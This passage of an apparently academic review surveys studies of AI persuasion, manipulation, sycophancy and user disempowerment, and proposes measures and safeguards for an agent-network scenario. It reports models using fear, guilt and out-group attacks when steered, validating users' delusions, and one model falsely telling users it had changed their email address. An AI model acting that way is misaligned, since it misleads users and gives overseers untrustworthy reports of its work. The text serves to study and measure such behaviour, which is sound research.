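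Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. Part of that contrast comes from the cards used as a comparison for the model. Only 17% of participants moved further after reading the finance cards, compared with 58% after the health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users. Under explicit steering, the model moved a larger share of people further in health (59%) than in finance (49%). They acknowledge that the cards may explain some of the difference, and adding a group that received no influence would show how much.

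The money result in finance is also hard to interpret as harm. Participants staked their bonus on an allocation they had just chosen, and the stake could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, a £1 stake would return about £1.17 on average, so accepting the bet was not obviously a mistake. Discussing the funds may simply have made people more confident in their choice. Research ethics rule out causing participants real losses, so an experiment like this can show that a model changes decisions, but not that it causes the significant harm needed for the EU's ban on manipulative techniques to apply.

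Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they committed money more often in the policy and health experiments. These differences in how people responded to the tasks are a good reason to test in more than one country. But the comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they don't show that the model had more influence in one country than in another.

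### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative techniques, which they call cues, in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common. Even the 8.8% is worrying, because in that condition the model had only a goal and a warning not to deceive.

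Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but this made little difference to the outcome. In the policy experiments, 49% of opponents changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and equal shares of the two groups donated. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the comparison is fair, but it is not very precise. With about 500 people in each group, the results are compatible with an advantage for explicit steering of up to ten percentage points.

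In health, 55% of participants changed sides when the model was explicitly steered, against 41% when it was not. Participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (averaging 3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful. The instruction may have made the model less dull and more forthcoming. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation was responsible for the difference, and the finding that frequent cues do not consistently predict success comes mainly from one domain.

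In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which techniques work. A model may appeal to guilt because the person has already refused, just as influencers in the scheduling experiments may have threatened targets that were already holding out. The language model that counted the cues also matched human labels only 57% of the time on difficult cases, and such errors tend to make real relationships harder to detect.

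Developers can't measure the effect of manipulative messages by counting them. They also can't conclude that a model manipulated people because it influenced many of them, since it may have used ordinary arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

The study gives little attention to another result that bears more directly on manipulation. After the policy conversations, participants rated how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The average was 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, both above the midpoint of 3. Many participants apparently did not notice that the chatbot had argued for one side throughout. If manipulation is hidden influence, these ratings are better evidence of it than any of the changes in belief. The evidence would be stronger if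 the researchers had also asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

In their 2025 trials of 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for political persuasion. When they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, people's agreement with its position rose by 8.3 percentage points. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, agreement rose by 10.6 points. Some psychological strategies, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

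Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. Giving them details such as the person's initial attitude and politics added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Conversation had a much larger effect, and was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

The focus on facts made claims less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise agreement by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. About 30% of the claims would then be inaccurate, up from 16%.

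The trials give little evidence that false claims persuade because they are false and so can be as dramatic as needed. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than before. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of lying. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

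### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Participants chatted by text about a UK policy without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with an ordinary online worker raised agreement by 4.7 points, one with a professional canvasser by 6.9, and one with an elite debater by 8.3. Four of the debaters were former world champions. Conversations with the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points on average.

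The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI without the limit wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Because the limit covered both length and speed, we can't tell which mattered more. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness.

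A large number of claims might persuade people in at least three ways. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last way would bypass their reasoning, since thirty weak claims would work as well as thirty good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could find out by adding irrelevant facts to some conversations and checking whether those facts also persuade.

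Accuracy seems to have made little difference, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These participants' opinions therefore seem to have had little epistemic integrity. But this finding is about the audience and doesn't make the persuader a manipulator. People who listened to human persuaders were in the same position.

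In a final experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, increased the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased it by 7 pence. Participants also felt that the AI did more than the canvassers to make them anticipate regret and to draw them into a commitment step by step, which both sound like pressure. But they rated the AI higher on every item, including empathy and enjoyment, so the ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. An evaluation of the transcripts for manipulative techniques, like the one at DeepMind, could help show whether the AI used pressure as well as facts.

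### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 trials, people kept 36–42% of their original change in opinion. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

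In the simulation by de Curtò and de Zarzà, exposure fades by the same share at every step. If an effect faded this way and 40% of it was left after one month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants, but it suggests that part of the influence on people fades quickly while another part lasts, which a single fading rate can't reproduce.

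Small lasting effects are evidence against the fear that one conversation can permanently change someone's politics. But people who use an assistant every day have many conversations with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The simulations assume that influence accumulates, but neither set of trials tests this.

### Flattery, reliance and handing over judgement

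Beyond the effect of any single attempt to persuade, repeated use of an assistant could leave people less able, or less inclined, to judge for themselves, even if the assistant has no hidden goal. To look for signs of this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In an accompanying example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower them by wrongly telling them that the land is scrub, pressuring them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or drafting a public comment that doesn't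 express their position.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For beliefs, they looked for conversations in which the assistant could distort the user's view of reality, and they gave the most severe rating to cases such as the assistant confirming a delusion. For values and actions, they looked for users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant.

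Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. At a rate of 0.076%, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

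Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Suppose only 30 conversations in 100,000 were truly severe and the classifier wrongly added 46 of the other 99,970. The reported rate would be 0.076%, and most of the cases counted would be errors. The rates could also be too low, because an initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

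The assistant most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, agreeing too readily with what they already believed. Outright fabrication was rare. In one pattern, users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them asked whether they were crazy. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as confirmation, and the users built more elaborate theories on each reply. This is hard to describe as one party influencing another, since the user supplied the belief and asked for the support. It can still weaken the user's reasoning, because agreement from an assistant that always agrees is not evidence that the belief is true.

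### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their own values.

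This difference probably arises because people can only object to a loss they notice. Someone who falsely comes to believe that their neighbours are spying on them may be grateful for the apparent discovery, but someone who lost a friend after sending a message the assistant drafted knows that something went wrong. If developers train a model on such ratings, they may therefore discourage harms that users notice while rewarding those that go unnoticed.

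These ratings are limited evidence of preference because they apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and don't show how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. An experiment that randomly gives people a flattering or a candid answer to the same personal question could distinguish liking flattery from liking the topics where it occurs.

### Whether anyone lost autonomy

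In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, a loss of autonomy is only inferred. They found signs of actual distortion in a smaller number, affecting beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgements.

The evidence about actions is the most convincing. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which came close to reporting directly that the choice had not come from their own reasoning. The evidence about beliefs is weaker because a language model had to judge from the transcript alone that the user's new view was false, and most of these users still held that view at the end.

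The true rates may well be higher, because people who regret something days later seldom return to the same conversation to say so. But people also regret messages they wrote entirely by themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

The evidence on reliance is even harder to interpret. Some users asked whether they should shower or eat first, or wrote that they could not think for themselves. Strong reliance was associated with more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had occurred. But many of these users were in a crisis, and people who can hardly decide anything have good reason to ask for help. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately rather than following users over time, so they could not tell whether the assistant had weakened these users' judgement or whether their judgement was already failing.

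The researchers found that concerning conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. The same people may have been growing more dependent, but it could equally be that different people were leaving ratings or that users had become more willing to disclose personal problems. Showing that repeated use erodes judgement would require a trial that gives people different assistants, or none, for several months and then has everyone make some decisions without help. Heavy use or a wish to keep using the assistant would not be enough evidence, because people also like to keep useful tools.

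### Corrected beliefs and welcome delegation

Persuasion can also leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which followed participants for two months. The study is the strongest evidence against treating a large, lasting change of belief as a sign of lost autonomy. If a conversation gives someone good reasons to drop a false belief, they reason from better information afterwards, and their later choices are more their own.

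In 2026, Costello and other researchers reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. People's protection therefore depends more on the model's accuracy and the intentions of whoever instructs it than on the conversational format. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, while others were far less accurate. The fair comparison for a chatbot's political argument is the leaflet or canvasser it replaces, which may also be misleading.

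Handing over decisions isn't necessarily a loss. Sharma and colleagues note that people who use satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars without losing control over where they go. Patients defer to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. On their definition, deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. They accept that the high ratings might reflect a robust human wish to defer.

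A thumbs up straight after a conversation is poor evidence for that, however, because someone who has come to believe a false theory also gives one. Better evidence would come from people who know what they gave up and still endorse the arrangement later. A resident who tells a household agent to charge the car whenever the line has spare capacity makes one decision for hundreds of evenings, and may be glad never to think about it again. But the resident's endorsement of that arrangement doesn't extend to the agent obeying a false fire alarm raised by the coordinator.

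### From one conversation to a population

All of these studies examined conversations between one person and one model. No participant heard an opposing persuader, discussed the conversation with other people or watched what others were doing, all of which matter in a group. Akbulut and colleagues accept that their design only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

Reach can also outweigh persuasiveness. Suppose 5% of a town's residents discuss a policy with a persuasive AI, and the effect on them is the same as in the 2026 experiments. The average opinion in the whole town then shifts by

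0.05 × 12.9 = 0.6 points

at first and by about 0.1 points some months later. Even this may be too high, because participants in the trials were paid to talk for a median of 14 minutes. It would be too low if residents passed on what they had heard. We can't take the rate of passing on from simulated networks, since the agents in them read and repost whenever the program tells them to.

Results from people are difficult to apply to agents because their memories work differently. Most of a conversation's effect on a person fades within months, while the messages an agent stores stay in its memory unchanged. Agents may also respond differently to a large number of claims, since an agent with access to the facts could check 37 claims in seconds, which no participant could do while chatting.

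Flattery could affect a group in ways that can't be seen in any single conversation. The value judgements in the study by Sharma and colleagues were most often about other people in the user's life, who had no chance to reply. Suppose two neighbours blame each other for overloading the line. Each describes the evening to the same assistant, which tells each that the other is being selfish. Both might give the conversation a thumbs up, but they would then be less likely to cooperate than if neither had asked.

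To measure effects like these, researchers would have to assign whole neighbourhoods, not just individuals, to different assistants. They could then compare how well people in each neighbourhood cooperate, including residents who never used an assistant.

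## Measuring manipulation, autonomy and epistemic integrity

An evaluator can look for manipulation in the message, in how much the target changes, in the quality of the target's reasoning or in the state of the whole group. If the coordinator sends a false fire alarm that no household believes, an evaluator can tell that something was wrong only from the message. If every household believes the alarm, their choices may change about as much as they would after a convincing forecast, so an evaluator can't tell the two apart by the size of the change.

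### The message

Checking messages for false claims, threats or appeals to fear catches even failed attempts at manipulation, and a developer can do it before releasing a model. But it misses omissions, such as the coordinator forwarding only the high sensor readings, and influence without words. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, likes made up 76–80% of GPT-4.1 targets' actions when there was one persuader, and a like contains no claim to check. Reading the persuaders' private plans would not have solved this problem, because only 72.7% of the persuasion techniques they planned appeared in their messages.

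How forceful a message seems is a poor predictor of its effect. Basta and colleagues had four people rate how much pressure a set of statements put on the reader, ranging from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable". Of the seven models that received the statements, only one gave in more often to the stronger ones, and two gave in less often.

Some benchmarks test whether an assistant's replies support the user's agency. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested 25 models on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 queries for each behavior. Each reply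 starts with 10 points, and another model deducts points for each fault. For example, if a student asks for guidance but not the answer, a reply loses 7 points for giving the answer away and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. In the value manipulation tests, the user holds an odd value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and faces a choice where following it means giving up money or some other ordinary benefit. A model loses points for steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. But an open warning such as "this will cost you a lot of money" gives the user a reason, so a low score is weak evidence of manipulation in the sense that philosophers debate.

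Raters often disagree about such replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard or training target, and note that it tests single replies, although longer conversations also affect agency.

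Later benchmarks address some of these limits. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe HumanAgencyBench as one of several benchmarks with a narrow focus. ImpactBench combines 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks and tests each in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Ten models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these rates don't show how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. In a sample of conversations, the automated judge agreed with the majority of expert reviewers 83.3% of the time.

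*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) is closer to the situation of a household agent. It tests whether a personal agent acts for its user on a platform with different interests, varying one pressure at a time to measure its effect. Across 17 open-weight models, the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules had the largest effects, and the platform's ranking of options had a smaller one. In these tests, the most faithful agents also bothered their users least with questions.

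All three benchmarks use simulated users, so they measure a model's behavior but not its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues consider this a basic limit, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their view. A benchmark can still count attempts at manipulation, which matter if process harm matters, meaning the harm of manipulative methods themselves, whether or not they work.

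### The change in the target

To measure the effect of a message, an evaluator has to estimate what the target would have done without it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the target's probable choices after the actual message with its choices averaged over the messages the influencer might have sent. For one target, the influence of message *m* in situation *s* is

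I = Σ_a p(a | m, s) × log₂[ p(a | m, s) / p̄(a | s) ],

where *a* ranges over the target's possible choices and

p̄(a | s) = Σ_m′ p(m′ | s) × p(a | m′, s)

is the average, with each possible message *m*′ weighted by how likely the influencer was to send it. The result is 0 if the message makes no difference. For several targets, one adds up the results.

Suppose a coordinator is equally likely to warn of a shortage or to report that all is well. A household agent cuts back with a probability of 90% after a warning and 10% after a reassuring message, so its average is 50%. The influence of a warning is

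0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits.

This calculation does not depend on whether there is a shortage. An accurate forecast and a false fire alarm get the same score if they change the agent's choice equally. A high score therefore shows that the message affected the choice, but not that it was manipulative.

A small measured influence doesn't rule out manipulation either. If the coordinator sends the warning on 90% of evenings, the agent's average rises to 82% and the measured influence of a warning falls to 0.04 bits. If it sends the warning every evening, the measured influence is zero, because there is no other message to compare it with. To detect a coordinator that warns every evening, an evaluator should fix the comparison messages in advance and include silence among them.

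Jaques and colleagues devised the measure as a reward for training agents. Their agents played two apple-gathering games in which groups did better if they cooperated. Groups collected more apples when the training also rewarded influence. In one case, an agent learned to move only when chasing an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that an apple was outside the neighbour's view.

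They concede that an agent can influence another's actions without cooperating, but argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. A listener is free to ignore messages and is rewarded only for what it earns in the game, so it should learn to respond only to useful information. This is a good argument for listeners that keep learning from the results, but it applies less well to an agent that runs on a language model no longer being trained and meets an influencer for the first time. Even a listener that keeps learning can reasonably trust a coordinator that is usually honest, and so be deceived on the one occasion when it lies.

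### What belief probes measure

An agent's beliefs can change before it has any choice to make, which is when a belief probe is useful. The probe in *Belief Cascades* turned the model's probabilities for its seven answers, from *p*₁ for strong disagreement to *p*₇ for strong agreement, into the score

b = Σ p_k × (k − 1) / 6.

Averaging the answer options, weighted by their probabilities, picks up small shifts that a single answer would miss. But it gives the same score of 0.5 to an agent that is certain to choose the middle option and to one that is equally likely to choose either extreme. Reporting the spread as well as the average would distinguish them.

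The wording of the question can affect the answer too. Suppose a household agent gives a score of 0.7 to "there will be a shortage tonight" and 0.6 to "there will be no shortage tonight". Consistent scores would add up to 1, so this agent tends to agree with whichever statement it is given. Subtracting the second score from 1 gives 0.4, and averaging that with 0.7 gives 0.55, which is much closer to neutral than 0.7. Using the same wording in every round makes the rounds comparable, but if reading many posts makes the agent more agreeable, that change will look like persuasion.

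The answer may not be a belief at all. *Belief Cascades* cites several studies that found models' apparent attitudes unstable or hard to interpret as genuine beliefs, and it treats its own scores as stances elicited by the probe. Researchers can leave the philosophical dispute open and test whether the answer is stable enough to be useful for prediction. It should stay the same when the question is reworded, and it should match what the agent does when its choice has consequences. The match with action needs its own test, because persuasion changed stated views and actions by different amounts in debates run by Geng and colleagues.

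The probe in these networks also included each target's feed with the question. This reduces the weight of the most recent post, because the model sees up to ten discussions at once. But the score could reflect the feed more than any opinion the agent would carry into another task. Asking again without the feed would show how much of the effect remains. The researchers measured each model's opinion without a persona or feed before the runs, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the model's own leanings.

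Probes are still useful because agents seldom mention a change of position, and asking them directly is not a good substitute. Basta and colleagues asked models that had just abandoned an answer whether the user's message had changed it. Ministral 8B, a small model, did not attribute the change to the message in 30.5% of the cases where its original answer had been right, although nothing else could have prompted the change. The rate was below 10% for most of the other models. These figures are less reliable than the study's other results because human coders agreed only moderately about which replies attributed the change to the message.

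Models' reports of their own actions also need checking. In the same study's customer-support task, Ministral 8B told 20% of verified users that it had changed their email address when it had not. A researcher who read only its messages would have counted those requests as successes.

### The quality of the target's reasoning

A target with sound judgment changes its mind when the other side is right and holds firm when the other side is wrong. Counting how often it resists measures only the second. Basta and colleagues measured both with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes.

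They began with questions that a model had answered the same way four times. When the model's answer was right, a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong one, and when its answer was wrong, the user pressed it to accept the right one. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand. If *H* is the share of valid corrections the model accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

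discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means the agent is better at telling corrections from manipulation. A negative *c* means it gives in readily, and a positive *c* means it is reluctant to give in.

Consider two invented agents:

| Agent | Accepts valid corrections | Accepts manipulations | Discrimination | Bias |
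|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Wary | 50% | 15% | 0 + 1.04 = 1.04 | +0.52 |

The wary agent resists 85% of manipulations and the trusting one only 40%, but they are almost equally good at telling manipulation from legitimate influence. The wary agent resists more because it needs more convincing before it agrees to anything.

Whether the trusting or the wary agent does better depends on the mix of messages they receive. If 80 of 100 messages are manipulative and the rest are valid corrections, the trusting agent makes 50 mistakes (it accepts 48 manipulations and rejects 2 corrections) and the wary one makes 22. If the proportions are reversed, the trusting agent makes 20 mistakes and the wary one makes 43. A test that contains only manipulative messages will always favour the wary agent, and would give a perfect score to an agent that rejects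 every message.

Among the real models, the two GPT-6 versions discriminated best, with *d*′ between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. When the user simply repeated an answer, DeepSeek accepted it almost as often when it was wrong (93%) as when it was right (96%), while GPT-6 Luna accepted 25% of wrong answers and 83% of right ones. A test that used only right answers would make DeepSeek look more open to correction than GPT-6 Luna.

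Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook they couldn't consult than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also made four of them worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. A lower rate of giving in can be misleading, because a model may also reject more valid corrections. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if it failed a re-check or the user offered a fact or argument that held up. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to false claims of expertise in 11% of cases instead of 97%, but it also accepted valid corrections from supposed experts in only 38% of cases instead of 99%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept either kind of correction and no better at telling them apart.

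In this experiment, *d*′ is an imperfect measure of good reasoning because the user never gave an argument, even when right. A model that accepts the right answer because the user claims to be a specialist counts as having accepted a valid correction, although it was given no good reason. The only sound way for a model to tell right corrections from wrong ones was to solve the question again, so *d*′ partly measures how well it does on a second attempt. The two halves of the test also used different questions, because only a wrong answer can be corrected, and the cited textbooks were real only when the user was right.

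The score also becomes unreliable when acceptance rates are close to 0 or 100%. Llama accepted nearly everything, right or wrong. At rates that high, two more concessions in 150 conversations can change *d*′ by more than 0.3, so Basta and colleagues don't interpret Llama's baseline scores. Harder or milder tests that keep both rates away from these extremes would give more information about such a model.

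A person's autonomy includes both the present choice and the ability to make later ones. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment covers only the present choice, so it could leave out someone who makes good decisions with an assistant's help while losing the ability to make them alone.

Asking people how much control they feel they have is not enough to establish whether they have been manipulated or have lost autonomy. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, found that they consistently associated sustained use with gains in agency. It also warns that a boost to perceived agency may not lead to a material benefit or a lasting ability. Someone misled by a flattering assistant could report the same gain. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for designing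 personal agents, suggests comparing users with a baseline and asking whether an agent's help changed their later ability to understand and decide. That would be a better measure of lasting autonomy, though it takes longer and requires people to make some decisions unaided.

### The state of the group

A group measure can reveal a problem that no single choice shows. Suppose the honest coordinator's households cut back at a rate of 80% on nights of shortage and 10% on normal nights, while the alarmist's cut back at 80% on both. Applied to whole neighbourhoods, the signal-detection formula gives a discrimination of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 for the honest coordinator's households and 0 for the alarmist's, even though the alarmist's households would have the higher cooperation rate over the year.

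A group can also lose independent judgment while each member remains fairly accurate. If *n* agents estimate tonight's load and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With forty agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The correlation could come from one persuasive influencer, from agents copying one another or from a shared language model, so the number shows how vulnerable the group is without showing who is responsible. Group averages can also hide a small minority that bears most of the pressure.

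Researchers often combine several measures into one score, and how they combine them can determine which population scores higher. For example, the result could depend on the method if population A scored 0.95 for cooperation and 0.40 for autonomy, while population B scored 0.65 for both.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.675 | 0.650 | A |
| Average with 60% of the weight on autonomy | 0.620 | 0.650 | B |
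| Product | 0.380 | 0.423 | B |
| Product, with autonomy rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1 | 0.665 | 0.536 | A |

A weighted average lets high cooperation make up for low autonomy at a fixed rate. In this example, B scores higher once autonomy has more than about 55% of the weight. A product gives lower scores when the terms are unbalanced, and a zero on any term makes the whole score zero. This suits a term that other terms should not be able to compensate for, but it also gives all populations with a zero the same score, however much they differ on the other terms.

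Multiplying scores still involves a choice of weights. The last row describes the same two populations as the others but gives autonomy a floor of 0.5, which narrows the difference in autonomy between them and reverses which one scores higher. The autonomy formulas behind the Ethical Cooperation Score have a similar floor. Anyone who multiplies scores therefore needs to justify what counts as zero on each scale, as they would justify the weights in an average.

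Some kinds of criteria can also get more weight by accident. Of the 809 criteria in ImpactBench, 460 reward good behavior and 349 check for harm. A plain average would give the first group 57% of the weight, only because contributors supplied more criteria of that kind. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that a single score hides differences between areas, since a model can support physical health while undermining learning or relationships.

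The safest practice is to publish the separate scores and show how the ranking changes over a reasonable range of weights. If one population is better on every measure, it ranks higher under any positive weights. If the ranking does change, it depends on a value judgement that the experiment doesn't settle, and a composite score only hides who made that judgement. A flawed component, such as an autonomy score that penalises agents for believing the truth, as in the "autonomy paradox", will also mislead however the scores are combined.

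### A test that separates good reasons from manipulation

A better test would change whether a message is true while keeping its wording the same. The coordinator could send "The forecast puts us 6% over the limit from six to eight" on evenings when this is true and on evenings when it is false. Tone, length and labels could not then explain a difference in the response. The household agents would need access to the load data, because without it they couldn't be expected to tell the true messages from the false ones.

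Half of the agents would also learn the influencer's aim: the coordinator earns a point for every home that cuts back, and it sends this message whatever the load. Another group would receive no message. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share that cut back | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 10% |
| Message, aim hidden | 80% | 70% |
| Message, aim disclosed | 75% | 20% |

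When the aim is hidden, the message raises the share of agents that cut back by 40 percentage points if it is true and by 60 if it is false. Disclosing the aim removes most of the false message's effect but little of the true one's, and discrimination rises from 0.3 to 1.5. This would be good evidence that the false message had worked by keeping the agents from checking. If disclosure had reduced both effects equally, it might only have made the agents warier.

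Disclosure won't expose an open guilt trip, because guilt can work even on a target who knows what the influencer wants. The experiment therefore needs another version of the message that gives the same facts but adds shame or a ten-second deadline. Since the facts are the same, any additional cutting back comes from the pressure.

The same design would work with people, but it would need many participants. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 390 participants in each of two groups. Detecting a ten-point effect of disclosure on the gap between true and false messages takes about 780 in each of four groups.

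Delayed re-testing would show which effects of the influence last. Researchers could re-test people after several weeks, and agents after removing the message from their context. A lasting change doesn't show that the targets were persuaded by good reasons, because false beliefs can last too. The re-test should therefore include a new evening with new data and no coordinator, to see whether the targets still respond to the state of the grid. With people, the delay conflicts with the duty to correct falsehoods promptly, so the false messages would have to concern something harmless or fictitious.

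Finally, the targets should be able to reconsider their decision after they see all the data and learn how the coordinator chose its message. They need enough time to do this and must be able to reverse the decision without a penalty. Keeping the final choice does not by itself give a person control, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues about work that people delegate to an assistant.

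Some targets will change their answer just because someone asks them to think again. When Basta and colleagues asked models only to double-check, the models abandoned up to 21% of their correct answers and up to 40% of their wrong ones, depending on the model. A comparison group should therefore get the same request without the new information. If 30% of households reverse their decision after getting the request with the information, and 10% do so after the request alone, the information accounts for about 20 percentage points.

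Even then, people may stick to a choice because they have already made it in front of someone. Another group could see all the data from the start. If 25% of that group cut back, compared with 45% of those who reconsidered, the original message would still be affecting the targets' decisions after they had learned everything it left out.

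## Safeguards and their costs

When a test shows that a coordinator misleads its households, an operator or regulator can intervene in how the coordinator writes its messages, the channel that carries them, the agents that read them, or how the group makes decisions. Each kind of safeguard also blocks or delays some honest influence.

### Rules for the sender

An operator can block certain messages before anyone reads them. For example, de Curtò and de Zarzà's filter rejected messages that used fear, misleading claims or high intensity. In the follow-up, it did as well as a more elaborate selector.

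Such a filter judges features of a message, but whether a message gives a good reason also depends on the facts and on what the sender left out:

| Message | Is it a good reason to cut back? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| "The transformer is on fire" (false) | No | Blocks it |
| "The transformer is on fire" (true) | Yes | Blocks it |
| Three high readings chosen from ten | No | Lets it through |
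| The complete forecast | Yes | Lets it through |

A warning about a real fire should be frightening and urgent. The filter could exempt true warnings, but to identify them it would need the transformer's temperature as well as the text. A message giving only three of the ten readings passes any test of tone or truth, so a rule to stop it has to cover how the coordinator chooses what to send, for example by requiring it to forward all ten. An agent can read ten numbers with almost no effort, but a busy resident may not bother.

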